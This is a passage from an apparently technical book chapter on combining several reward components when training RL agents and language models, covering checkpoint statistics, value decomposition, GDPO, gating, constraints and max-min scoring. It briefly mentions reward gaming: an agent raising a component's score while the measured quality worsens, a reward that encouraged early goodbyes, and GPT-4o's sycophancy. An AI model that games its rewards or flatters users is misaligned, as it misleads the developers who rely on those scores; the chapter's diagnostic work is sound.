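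Small tests are also unreliable for picking the best checkpoint, because the highest of several noisy scores is often a lucky one. Verma's preferred checkpoint scored 66.7 percent on about 36 questions from TriviaQA and 41.7 percent on about 36 from another set, Natural Questions. On 500 questions from each set, it scored 55.6 and 35.0 percent.

More questions give a better estimate of one model, but they don't show whether the same reward would cause the same loss in another run. That takes repeated runs with different random seeds. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference to detect, Verma uses this formula for the number of runs per version:

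runs = 2·σ²·(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ²

The constants correspond to a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detection. If σ is 5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points requires 16 runs of each version, and detecting a difference of 2 points requires 99. A developer who only has to decide whether to stop the current run doesn't need these repeated runs.

### Setting a floor

The floor for a component should reflect the largest loss the designer would accept, with some allowance for noise. Suppose the starting model scores 60 percent on a component, the designer sets the floor at 56 percent, and each check uses 500 new questions. If the model's true score stays at 60 percent, its measured score will still fall below the floor in about 3 percent of checks. Over 20 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50 percent. If an alarm requires two low scores in a row, that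 chance drops to about 2 percent.

Stopping at the first dip can also be a mistake when the dip is real. In Liu and colleagues' run with separately normalised rewards, for example, correctness dipped early and then recovered. Verma found that the training curves in his runs lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, and he advises developers to measure this delay in their own systems before setting a stopping rule.

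Waiting is also risky because a component that has fallen close to zero is hard to recover, so the floor should be well above zero. A developer can use a higher level as a warning and a lower one to stop the run, and can save checkpoints often enough to return to one from before the fall.

Verma also suggests general alarms, such as entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps or divergence from the reference model above about 0.5. These thresholds are starting values from one developer's experience. The alarms are meant to detect a collapse of the whole policy, and a model can neglect one component without triggering either.

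### One value estimate for each component

Component scores show how much reward an agent earned from each component, but not which component led it to choose an action. Value decomposition can show this for agents that take many small actions, such as walking robots. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

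Many algorithms learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the average discounted return from taking action a in situation s and following the current policy afterwards. Normally, the network estimates one such number for the blended reward. In value decomposition, it estimates a separate Q_i for every component, and the total follows from these:

Q(s, a) = w1·Q_1(s, a) + ... + wn·Q_n(s, a)

This works because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The blended reward must be a weighted sum, but each component can be a complicated function of the situation. The separate estimates do not include the weights, so a developer can calculate how the current policy would score under other weights without further training. This score does not predict what the agent would do after training with those weights.

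MacGlashan and colleagues built this into Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the algorithm in the Meta-World experiments, and called the result SAC-D. For each stored step of experience, SAC-D does the following:

1. It samples a possible next action, a', from the current policy in the next situation, s'.
2. It computes a target for every component, y_i = r_i + γ·Q_i(s', a'), where r_i is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor.
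3. It moves each estimate Q_i towards its own target.
4. It adjusts the policy to raise the weighted sum of the estimates.

SAC also pays the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and SAC-D treats this bonus as one more component.

SAC-D also had to change how SAC combines its two value networks. SAC uses the lower of their two estimates to avoid overrating actions. Suppose one network predicts 5 for forward movement and −3 for energy use, and the other predicts 3 and −1. Both predict a total of 2. Taking the lower number for each component gives 3 and −3, a total of 0, which is too low. SAC-D instead uses all the estimates from the network with the lower total. A version that took the minimum for each component did significantly worse than SAC.

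With this correction and CAGrad, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall on eight simulated control tasks, though its results varied more. CAGrad, used here to resolve conflicts between the prediction errors of the separate estimates, makes training much slower. On one walking task, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, while SAC-D completed 142 without CAGrad and 26 with it.

### Measuring a component's influence

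A component can have a high predicted value and still play no part in the agent's choice. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore ask how much the agent's action would change without the component. Comparing two fully trained agents would answer this directly but take too long, so they compare one small improvement step with the component and one without it:

I_i = λ·|∇Q − ∇Q_without i|

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action, meaning the change in the action that would raise the value fastest, and λ is the size of the step. The two Q-functions differ only by w_i·Q_i, so for a positive weight the formula reduces to

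I_i = λ·w_i·|∇Q_i|

Influence is thus the component's weight times its sensitivity to the action. Dividing by the sum over all components gives the fractional influence. An invented example is a spacecraft that controls a main engine and a side engine, with every weight equal to 1:

| Component | Predicted value | Gradient for the two engines | Length | Fractional influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
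| Position | −10 | (3, 4) | 5 | 83% |
| Fuel | −2 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 17% |
| Landing | 80 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0% |

Landing has by far the highest predicted value, but a small change to either engine would not alter that value, so landing has no influence on this action.

A component may have low influence because it is unnecessary, because another component outweighs it, or because the agent hasn't yet found out how to affect it. High influence doesn't prove that a component is doing well. When an action maximises the total and isn't at the limits of the engines, the weighted gradients cancel out. With only two components, each would then have a fractional influence of one half, whatever its score. The measure is more informative when there are several components or the policy is still improving.

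It also requires a Q-function, which GRPO does not have. For language models trained with GRPO, a component's weight times its spread serves a similar purpose.

### Design faults that the separate estimates exposed

MacGlashan and colleagues used these tools on two standard tasks. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. The agent landed successfully, but its prediction of the landing reward stayed flat at the end of an episode, when it should have risen as the reward approached. The simulator gives this reward only after the craft has stood still for many steps. The agent's inputs do not change during the wait, so they don't indicate how long it has lasted.

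The team added the time since the craft stopped moving as an input. They trained a value network with and without it on 2,000 saved flights and compared the predictions for the last 25 steps of successful landings. With the input, the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between predicted and actual returns rose from 0.52 to nearly 1. A single value for the blended reward would have mixed this error with the predictions for the other components.

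Another fault was that the agent sometimes predicted a positive return from the crash penalty, which can only be zero or negative. Limiting the prediction to zero or below made it easier to interpret, but did not improve the policy in this case.

The third example, from a harder version of a walking task called Bipedal Walker, is the closest to neglect. The reward pays for forward progress and penalises falling. Random movements usually end in a fall, so the agent learned early to stand still. Influence showed that the falling penalty dominated its choices at this stage, and the predicted return from forward progress was close to zero. The team started the falling penalty's weight at 0.01 and let it rise to nearly 1 over about a million training steps. Over ten runs, this clearly increased forward progress during the first 200,000 steps. The agent eventually learned to walk well without the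 change, so the neglect was temporary and the change sped up learning.

These cases are demonstrations on well-known tasks whose designers had already chosen workable rewards. They show that the method can locate a fault, but not how often it would do so in a new project. A value estimate is only the network's prediction, so developers should check it against the agent's actual returns.

### Using the same idea to explain actions

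Researchers split up value functions to explain single decisions before MacGlashan and colleagues used them to diagnose training. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the reward difference explanation, which subtracts one action's component values from another's:

Δ(s, a1, a2) = Q(s, a1) − Q(s, a2)

Each Q here is a list with one value per reward component. Suppose firing the spacecraft's engine instead of coasting changes the predicted return by +6 for position, +3 for speed and −2 for fuel. These differences show what the agent gains and gives up by firing. A related method, the minimal sufficient explanation, keeps only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In this example, position alone is enough because its +6 outweighs the −2 for fuel.

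*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that such explanations may help non-experts understand how rewards affect an agent's decisions, but that people need further explanation before they can act on them. An explanation of one action can't show whether a component has declined over thousands of training steps. A developer has to track the values or influences throughout the run to detect such a decline.

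The separate values can be misleading if they describe a policy other than the one the agent is following. Hybrid Reward Architecture, an earlier method, learns each component's value as if the agent would pursue only that component from then on. Its value for landing could be high even if the agent, which also has to save fuel, never lands. SAC-D instead estimates every component's value under the policy the agent is following.

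### Removing one component

Retraining without one component (an ablation) tests directly whether that component affects the others. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs, with rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct programs short. They also trained a version with an additional reward for code that runs without errors. The table gives percentages for GRPO without the additional reward, then with it.

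| Benchmark | Tests passed | Over-long answers | Code with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2 → 68.1 | 5.2 → 11.2 | 25.0 → 20.3 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 → 65.6 | 14.2 → 19.3 | 14.1 → 3.9 |
| Codeforces | 68.1 → 69.5 | 18.1 → 16.9 | 7.0 → 2.5 |
| Taco | 45.1 → 44.4 | 11.8 → 14.7 | 37.7 → 30.0 |

Adding the reward for error-free code cut errors on all four benchmarks and hardly changed the share of tests passed, but over-long answers became more common on three. A developer who saw only the model with three rewards would not know that this reward might have weakened its control of length. The results don't show how much repeated runs vary, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

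The cause of such a change can still be unclear. When a developer removes a component, GRPO divides the remaining differences in reward by a smaller standard deviation, which gives the other components more influence. Length may therefore improve even if it never conflicted with the removed component.

Ablations require many training runs. With five components, a developer needs six runs to compare the full reward with versions that each lack one component, and 32 runs to test every combination. Training each of the six versions 16 times takes 96 runs. Verma planned to remove three components of the search agent's reward one at a time. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the search cost at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started when the book was published.

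A developer can get a rough answer with much less computation by using stored scores to recalculate the advantages without one component, then counting how many answers' advantages change from positive to negative. This measures the component's effect on the next update, but it can't be used to predict how the model would develop over hundreds of updates.

### From symptom to cause

The table lists patterns that help distinguish between a blended reward that favours the loss, a training failure and interference between tasks. It also includes some problems that can look like neglect.

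| What the records show | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A component falls, and every known policy that keeps it earns a lower blended reward | The blended reward favours the loss | Change the weights or the formula |
| A component falls, but another policy keeps it and earns a higher blended reward | Training failure | Compare the components' spreads and normalise them separately |
| A component is zero in almost every group | Too few successes to learn from | Train on it alone, with easier questions or more answers per question |
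| A task improves alone but not jointly, with equal practice | Interference | Try a larger network, and measure the cosine between the tasks' gradients |
| A component rises on new questions while an independent measure falls | The model exploits a flaw in the component | Read the answers with the highest scores |
| Format is perfect in training but poor in tests | The two use different prompt templates | Test with the exact training template |
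| A component's predicted value differs from its actual return | Missing input or a poorly trained estimate | Add the input and retrain the estimate on saved rollouts |
| All components are flat but still vary within groups | Slow or delayed learning | Continue for a fixed number of steps |

To separate the causes in the first two rows, the developer needs to compare the trained policy with others, such as earlier checkpoints or runs with different weights. Suppose the trained model scores 0.50 for correctness and 1.00 for brevity, which totals 1.50 at equal weights. A checkpoint that scores 0.62 and 0.85 is more correct, but its total is only 1.47, so it doesn't show that training failed. A checkpoint that scores 0.60 and 0.95 would show this, because its total is 1.55. Failing to find a policy with a higher total is weaker evidence that training succeeded, since a better policy may exist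 that nobody has trained.

If no suitable policy is available, the developer can raise the neglected component's weight for a while and then restore it. If the component then stays high and the blended reward under the original weights is higher than before, the original run was stuck at a worse policy. If the component falls again while the blended reward rises, the reward itself probably favours neglecting the component.

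Comparing joint training with separate training on each reward is more informative when the rewards belong to separate tasks. If several rewards score the same answer, interference is harder to establish because improving the answer on one reward may lower its score on another.

### What component records miss

An agent can game a component, so that the component's reward curve rises while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Meta's heart reward, for example, encouraged early goodbyes.

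**An average can hide a failing subgroup, even within one task.** A component that averages 90 percent could score almost 95 percent for most users and zero for the 5 percent who write in a particular language. Tracking each language separately would reveal this, but it takes far more data. Testing 20 subgroups with 500 questions each takes 10,000 questions per checkpoint. At the 5 percent significance level, about one of the 20 subgroups will seem to have changed at each checkpoint even when none has.

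**Developers can't record a score for a goal they haven't specified.** Even perfect records of GPT-4o's existing rewards might not have revealed its sycophancy. Gnani.AI's developers noticed that their model had become worse at Indian languages because they tested abilities that the reward did not cover. Other developers can do the same with a fixed set of tests for what the starting model could already do. They can also have people read randomly chosen answers, since a filter based on the existing scores would miss the same problems as the scores. When readers notice a new problem, developers can create a measure for it and use that to score stored answers from earlier checkpoints, to find out when the problem began.

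## Which ways of combining rewards keep every component in play?

No way of combining rewards protects every component in every case. Normalising each reward separately has the most direct evidence from language models, but its gains are often small. Gates, constraints and non-linear formulas can protect a chosen component more firmly, but each fails in some situations.

| Remedy | What it changes | Where it fails |
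|---|---|---|
| Separate normalisation | Every component has the same spread before the developer adds them | Noise and nearly perfect components gain influence |
| Gating | Answers that miss the main goal earn nothing on the secondary component | The agent almost never reaches the main goal |
| Constraint | The weight on a component rises until its score reaches a floor | The floor is out of reach, or no weight leads to the desired compromise |
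| Non-linear formula | The weakest component counts most | The weakest component cannot improve |

### Normalising each reward before adding

GRPO adds the components and then normalises the total, which gives most influence to the component with the largest weighted spread. Liu and colleagues reverse the order in GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. For answer i it computes

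A_i = w1·(r_1,i − m_1)/σ_1 + ... + wn·(r_n,i − m_n)/σ_n

where m_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of component k within the group. In a group where every component varies, each one's influence now depends only on its weight. GDPO then normalises these sums once more over the whole training batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this last step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

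In a comparison of two answers, GDPO gives an answer that wins on both of two rewards twice the advantage of one that wins on a single reward. GRPO gives them the same. Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO preserves differences between three answers whose totals are all 1, but this example doesn't work at equal weights:

| Answer | First reward | Second reward | First, normalised | Second, normalised | Sum |
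|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |

Each reward's advantages are non-zero, but they cancel when added together. The same happens in any group where every answer earns exactly one of two pass-or-fail rewards. GDPO therefore provides no more training signal than GRPO does from a direct trade-off at equal weights. This is reasonable, since equal weights mean the designer has no preference between the two rewards. A designer who prefers one can give it more weight.

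With three rewards, answers with equal totals can still receive nonzero advantages under GDPO. If two of four answers earn only the first reward, one earns only the second and one earns only the third, GDPO gives the first two answers −0.15 each and the other two +0.15 each, because a success counts for more when it is rarer in the group.

### How much it gains

Liu and colleagues' main comparisons, in percent, are these:

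| Task and model | Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| | Correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over-long answers | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
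| | Over-long answers | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| | Over-long answers | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs, so they are the more reliable half of the table. In mathematics, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and it was more accurate in 10. Its average accuracy gain across the five benchmarks was 3.2 points for the smallest model but only 0.6 and 0.3 for the other two. All three models were still less accurate on AIME than before training.

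Other teams found gains of similar or smaller size. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments with database queries, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.0 points on a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.6 on a 7-billion-parameter one. On instruction following, the gains were 0.3 and 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs. Each prompt in that task contained 5 to 13 requirements, each with its own pass-or-fail reward. Because these rewards were all of the same kind, they may have had similar spreads, in which case normalising them separately would make little difference.

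Wang and colleagues report a much larger gap in mathematics, 42.6 percent for GDPO against 33.2 for GRPO. But their GRPO run also had a format reward and a penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the gap can't be attributed to normalisation. The same caveat applies to the nearly 17-point difference between that GRPO run and their own method.

GDPO failed for Verma, whose book covers it in a chapter titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". An appendix contains logs of the runs, labelled G1 to G4. One developer's failure on a small budget is weak evidence against the method in general, but it is a good reason to keep a plain GRPO run for comparison.

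### Rare successes and noise

Dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges whatever caused the variation. Take 16 answers, of which eight have the right format and one other is correct but badly formatted. These are the advantages before GDPO's final normalisation:

| Answer | Number of answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | +0.88 | +2.87 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 8 | +0.88 | +0.74 |
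| Wrong, badly formatted | 7 | −1.13 | −1.26 |

GDPO reinforces the single correct answer almost four times as strongly as a well-formatted wrong one. This is useful if the answer really is correct, but an answer the checker wrongly marks correct gets the same advantage of +2.87. A learned score is riskier still, because two answers whose scores differ by a meaningless 0.001 get advantages as large as two whose scores differ by 0.5.

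To measure the effect of a faulty reward, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for correctness and brevity but set the length reward of some answers to zero regardless of their length. With 10 percent of answers affected, no method lost more than 0.4 points of correctness. With 30 percent, GDPO lost 5.9 points, at least half of what training had gained. A variant called DVAO, which also uses the rewards' standard deviations, lost 10.2 points and ended close to the untrained model. Each figure comes from a single run. The test had no GRPO run, so it doesn't show whether a plain sum of the rewards would have lost less.

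### Adjusting the weights during training

GDPO gives a component full weight even when it is almost perfect. Wang and colleagues' method, SA-MRPO, multiplies the weight of component k by

(1 − s_k)^γ

where s_k is its average score as a fraction of the maximum and γ sets the strength of the correction. If format averages 0.98 and correctness 0.02, a γ of 0.75 gives correctness about 18 times as much weight as format. At γ = 0 the method is the same as GDPO.

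SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, with one training run per version. A separate experiment with three runs per version shows what the method gave up in return. The last column adds the two rewards at equal weight:

| Version | Correctness | Length reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.445 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 | 1.462 |
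| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.456 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 | 1.439 |

The sum of the two rewards hardly changes, so SA-MRPO mostly shifts the balance between them. A smaller fixed weight on length might achieve the same balance, although in Liu and colleagues' runs only the smallest weight they tried, 0.25, clearly made over-long answers more common.

The correction does not guarantee each component a minimum score. As a component's score approaches its maximum, its weight approaches zero, and optimizing a conflicting component can then lower that score. The weight rises again as the score falls, which limits the loss, but the designer doesn't choose the level at which the score settles. The weight also depends on the distance to the nominal maximum, so a component with a low score keeps receiving weight even if it cannot improve.

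Another method, SAW, weights components by how much they vary relative to their average. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics test, it scored 47.4 percent, against 49.9 for SA-MRPO at almost the same answer length. With two or three runs each and standard deviations of about 2 points, that difference could be due to chance. Both scored well above GDPO's 42.6. But when Zhai and colleagues added SAW to GDPO for database queries, accuracy fell from 67.3 to 65.9 percent on the smaller model and rose from 71.6 to 72.2 on the larger one. Adaptive weights that help on one task therefore may not help on another.

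Zhai and colleagues' own method leaves each component's total credit alone and moves it between tokens. It multiplies the component's advantage at each token by

(1 − β) + β·(relevance of this token / average relevance)

where β is the share of the advantage that follows relevance. These factors average 1 over an answer. The method can therefore sit on top of any weighting scheme, and adding SAW to it raised accuracy by a further 0.4 and 0.3 points.

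### Limiting each component's update

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep the components separate until after clipping. PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit each update. Once an action's probability has moved a set amount, often 20 percent, in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. These algorithms usually clip the combined advantage, but the paper's method, D³PO, clips each component separately and then applies the weights.

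Suppose an action has an advantage of +3 on speed and −2 on energy, and each has a weight of one half. The combined advantage is +0.5, so ordinary PPO and D³PO at first raise the action's probability at the same rate. Once the probability has risen by more than 20 percent, PPO stops raising it. D³PO drops only the speed term, and the energy term, with its weighted advantage of −1, lowers the probability back towards the permitted range. A component that is outweighed by the others can therefore restrain a large change under D³PO, but it has no extra influence on a small one.

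Ambadkar and colleagues put more emphasis on cancellation. In their tests, when the advantages were added first, 60 to 65 percent of their combined size cancelled out, and components had conflicting gradients in 36 to 53 percent of training steps. Some of that cancellation is intended, since a weighted sum should give a small net value to an action that helps one goal and harms another.

D³PO trains one network that takes the user's weights as an input, and a second addition pushes it to behave differently for different weights. On a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, it reached a hypervolume of 2.88, against 1.17 for the best of five other methods. On a humanoid, the figures were 4.03 and 2.08. Without either addition, the humanoid policy collapsed to a single compromise whatever weights the user asked for. All methods trained on the same amount of experience, so this is good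 evidence that poor training had kept the other methods from finding many of the available compromises. But D³PO still adds the components linearly, and Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reach compromises in a dent of the Pareto front.

### Paying the easy reward only on success

A gate changes the reward itself. In Liu and colleagues' general form, a component keeps its score only if a more important component reaches a threshold, and otherwise earns zero. In their mathematics experiment, a short answer earned the length point only if it was correct, so a correct short answer earned 2 points, a correct long one earned 1, and any wrong answer earned 0.

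The gate can change which policy is best. In the earlier example, the careful policy gets 80 percent of answers right and 40 percent of its answers are short, while the terse policy gets 30 percent right and all its answers are short. Under the plain sum, the terse policy wins by 1.3 to 1.2. With the gate, it scores 0.6, while the careful one scores 0.8 + 0.8·0.4 = 1.12 if its correct answers are short as often as its wrong ones.

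The gate still permits some sacrifice of accuracy. Let p be the share of correct answers, q the share of those that are short, and w the weight on length. The average reward is

p·(1 + w·q)

Let p* be the highest accuracy that any policy can reach. The best policy under this reward earns at least p*, and if its own accuracy is p, it earns at most p·(1 + w). Its accuracy is therefore at least p*/(1 + w). A perfectly trained policy could fall short of the attainable accuracy by as much as half with a weight of 1, but by at most a fifth with a weight of 0.25.

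Gating also changes the training signal. In a group where every answer is wrong, an ungated length reward still varies and shortens the model's attempts at problems it has yet to solve. The gated reward is zero throughout such a group. Liu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, in percent, are consistent with this:

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Accuracy on five benchmarks | Answers over the limit on five benchmarks |
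|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.9 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7 | 12.3 | 70.3 | 4.9 |

With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the level before training, but the share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. A designer with a strict length limit might prefer the ungated version. The AIME gain amounts to little more than one of the benchmark's 30 problems, but accuracy also rose or held steady on three of the other four benchmarks and fell by only 0.4 points on the fourth. With GRPO, the gate weakened control of length even more and left average accuracy unchanged. Gating also made the effect of the weights more predictable. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.25, over-long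 answers became steadily more common.

A gate doesn't help when the agent almost never reaches the main goal. Most groups then contain no correct answer, so neither reward produces a signal. Without the gate, the model could at least learn the secondary skill. It also matters which reward depends on the other. Liu and colleagues' smaller tool-calling model initially used the right format in under 5 percent of its answers. If they had rewarded correctness only in well-formatted answers, roughly four in five of its groups of four would have received no reward at first. To avoid this, a developer can start with easier questions, lower the threshold, or add the gate once the model succeeds more often.

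A threshold also creates a jump in the reward. Suppose good search habits are worth 0.3 and the gate opens at an F1 of 0.5. An answer with an F1 of 0.49 earns 0.49 and one with 0.51 earns 0.81, although they are almost equally good. Verma's repaired search agent used a smooth gate named after the SiLU or Swish function,

x / (1 + e^(−x))

which is close to zero when x is well below zero and close to x when x is large. The simplest smooth gate just multiplies the secondary rewards by F1. The same two answers then earn 0.64 and 0.66. Verma's gated agent outperformed the surviving agent with a plain sum, but that comparison covers a single project.

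Gating works less well for penalties. If a gate multiplies the search penalty by F1, a completely wrong answer receives no penalty after ten searches, while a correct one receives the full penalty. The agent then has no reason to search less on questions it gets wrong. Gating only the bonuses avoids this, but it restores the incentive to search too little, which may have hurt Verma's original agent.

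### Setting a floor and letting the weight adapt

A constraint states the minimum directly. The agent maximises one component, A, subject to a floor b on another, B. Training usually handles the floor with a multiplier λ, a weight that changes as training proceeds:

1. Train the policy to raise A + λ·(B − b).
2. Measure the average of B.
3. Raise λ if B is below the floor and lower it if B is above, but never let it fall below zero.

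Take the cleaning robot with diminishing returns, where A = √x is the score for the dishes and B = √(1 − x) the score for the floor of the room. Suppose its owner wants the best dishes with B at 0.5 or more. Then 1 − x must be at least 0.25, so the robot spends x = 0.75 of the hour on the dishes and scores A = 0.87. The multiplier at this point follows from setting the marginal gains equal:

1/(2√x) = λ/(2√(1 − x)), which gives λ = 0.5/0.87 = 0.58

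Weights of 1 and 0.58 are in nearly the same ratio as the 0.63 and 0.37 that gave almost this result earlier. The constraint therefore leads to a weighted sum, but the designer chooses a minimum score and training finds the weight. If λ starts at zero and each step adds half of B's shortfall, λ goes through 0.25, 0.38 and 0.45 on its way to 0.58, while B rises from 0 to 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41. The final λ is also the rate at which the dishes score falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers that score by about 0.006.

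The agent has no incentive to exceed the floor when the components conflict. If the starting model scores 60 percent on B and the designer sets the floor at 56, we should expect B's score to drift down to 56. The designer therefore has to set the floor at a level they would accept.

**Floors out of reach.** Suppose the owner requires B to be at least 1.1, but a whole hour of sweeping yields only 1. The shortfall never closes, λ grows without end, and the robot abandons the dishes. An impossible floor on one component causes neglect of another. Two floors can also be reachable separately but not together. This robot can score 0.9 on dishes or 0.5 on sweeping, but not both, because the squares of its scores add up to 1. Training a policy on each component alone would reveal the first problem but not the second. A cap on λ limits the damage in both cases.

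**Oscillation.** With linear returns, the robot washes dishes all day if λ is below 1 and sweeps all day if λ is above 1. If the floor on sweeping is 0.5, λ climbs past 1 and the robot switches to sweeping, then λ falls below 1 and the robot switches back. Its average over training may satisfy the floor even though every saved version of the policy does only one job. Smaller updates to λ slow the swings, but no value of λ makes an even split better than the alternatives.

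Space Traders has the same difficulty. If the floor were 88 percent of missions completed, the multiplier would hover around 90 units of time per mission, where the best plan switches between one with 85 percent success and one with 100 percent. Training would never settle on the fixed plan with 90 percent success. Choosing at random between the other two, with an 80 percent chance of the faster 85 percent plan, would meet the floor on average and take an average of 11.2 units of time, but the developer would have to build that mixture deliberately.

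A multiplier also doesn't help while every answer scores zero on the component. Its value, λ, keeps growing without effect, so the first rare success may dominate an update.

Developers have used constraints in training language models since at least 2023. According to Liu and colleagues, Safe RLHF, published that year, separated people's judgements of helpfulness from their judgements of harmlessness and adjusted the balance between the two during training. It also set an upper limit on harm. Moskovitz and colleagues, also in 2023, used constraints as ceilings, to stop training from pushing a learned score beyond the range in which it is a useful guide to quality. In more recent work, neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared the newer methods with a floor on one component, so the case for constraints in GRPO training rests mainly on the mathematics.

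### Scoring the weakest component

Max-min training teaches the agent to raise its lowest component score instead of the sum. For a robot with increasing returns that must choose one fixed division of the hour, max-min favours half an hour on each job, because both jobs then score 0.25 instead of one scoring zero.

A designer has to decide whether to take the minimum of the average scores or the minimum within each episode. The choice can reverse the result. Compare two language models:

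| Model | Average correctness | Average brevity | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half its answers correct and long, half wrong and short | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40 percent correct and short, 60 percent wrong and long | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Taking the minimum of the averages favours the first model, which never gives an answer that is both correct and short, while taking the minimum within each answer favours the second. The per-answer minimum is usually closer to what a chatbot's designer wants, because each user sees one answer at a time. However, it also makes rewards rarer. If the components are pass-or-fail, an answer earns 1 only if it passes all of them, so training has the same cold start as with a gate.

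When applied to average scores, max-min acts like a weighted sum that puts all its weight on whichever component is currently lowest. This works badly if that component can't improve. Suppose correctness is stuck at 5 percent because the questions are too hard, while format is at 95 percent. Format could fall to 5 percent without lowering the minimum. The scores also need comparable scales. Otherwise, the component scored on the smallest scale will usually look weakest.

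Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score, has the same switching behaviour. A smooth version replaces the largest shortfall with

μ·ln(e^(d1/μ) + ... + e^(dn/μ))

where d_k is the weighted shortfall of component k and μ is a positive constant. If two components have equal weights and weighted shortfalls of 0.3 and 0.1, a μ of 0.1 puts 88 percent of the emphasis on the weaker one. At μ = 1 the split is 55 to 45, close to an ordinary sum.

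In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the smooth version on a simulated city in which an agent divides resources among competing demands. They trained one network with PPO to follow any weights a user supplies, and applied the formula to the rewards the agent received rather than to their long-run averages. They consider the formula more robust than a weighted sum when the Pareto front curves inwards, but it still failed when the front also had gaps.

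In one such problem, a demand earns nothing until the agent has produced more than five units for it. The sensible choices are to produce well over five or none. The agent often produced only a few units, which used up resources and earned nothing. In another problem, rewards for one objective were sparse, and the agent failed to reach that objective's highest scores even when the weights favored that objective.

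Three other methods also had failures. Pareto Set Learning (PSL) covered the largest hypervolume on most problems, but on three problems with five objectives, only 16, 9 and 22 percent of its solutions had no better alternative among its own results. The agent with the smooth Chebyshev formula did best on this measure overall and was the most robust on the hardest problems with sparse rewards or inward-sagging fronts. The methods differ in much more than their formulas, so Chebyshev scalarisation may not explain all of its advantage.

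A better formula may not be enough, as the demand with the five-unit threshold shows. When an agent that produces two units tries a third, that demand's reward doesn't change, so there is nothing to reinforce even if the formula puts all its weight on that component. The agent first has to produce a sixth unit by chance, or the designer has to reward progress towards it.

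## When is it better to train separate policies and combine them afterwards?

Separate training is better when one task doesn't benefit from training on the others and falls behind in a joint run. When the tasks help each other, joint training usually does about as well with less computation. A developer who trains separate policies also has to decide how much of one ability to give up for another when combining them.

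Most of the evidence concerns separate tasks, such as mathematics and coding, where each prompt clearly belongs to one specialist policy. Rewards that score the same answer are harder to separate, because a policy trained only for brevity would be a poor one to copy. One recent method for this case therefore combines the policies while they are still training.

### Mixing the policies' probabilities

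Liang and colleagues call this method PRISM. It learns one "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy for answers that fail on any of them. Each policy gives every possible next token a logit, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant. PRISM adds the positive policies' logits with weights and subtracts the negative policy's:

z = α1·z1 + ... + αn·zn − γ·z_neg, where α1 + ... + αn − γ = 1

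Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so a token needs some support from every positive policy. Here is an invented example with two positive policies, weights of 0.5 each and no negative policy:

| Next token | Correctness policy | Format policy | Coin toss between them | PRISM's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 11% |
| B | 30% | 49% | 39.5% | 56% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 30% | 33% |

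The mixture favours B, which both policies find acceptable. A coin toss would still produce A almost a third of the time.

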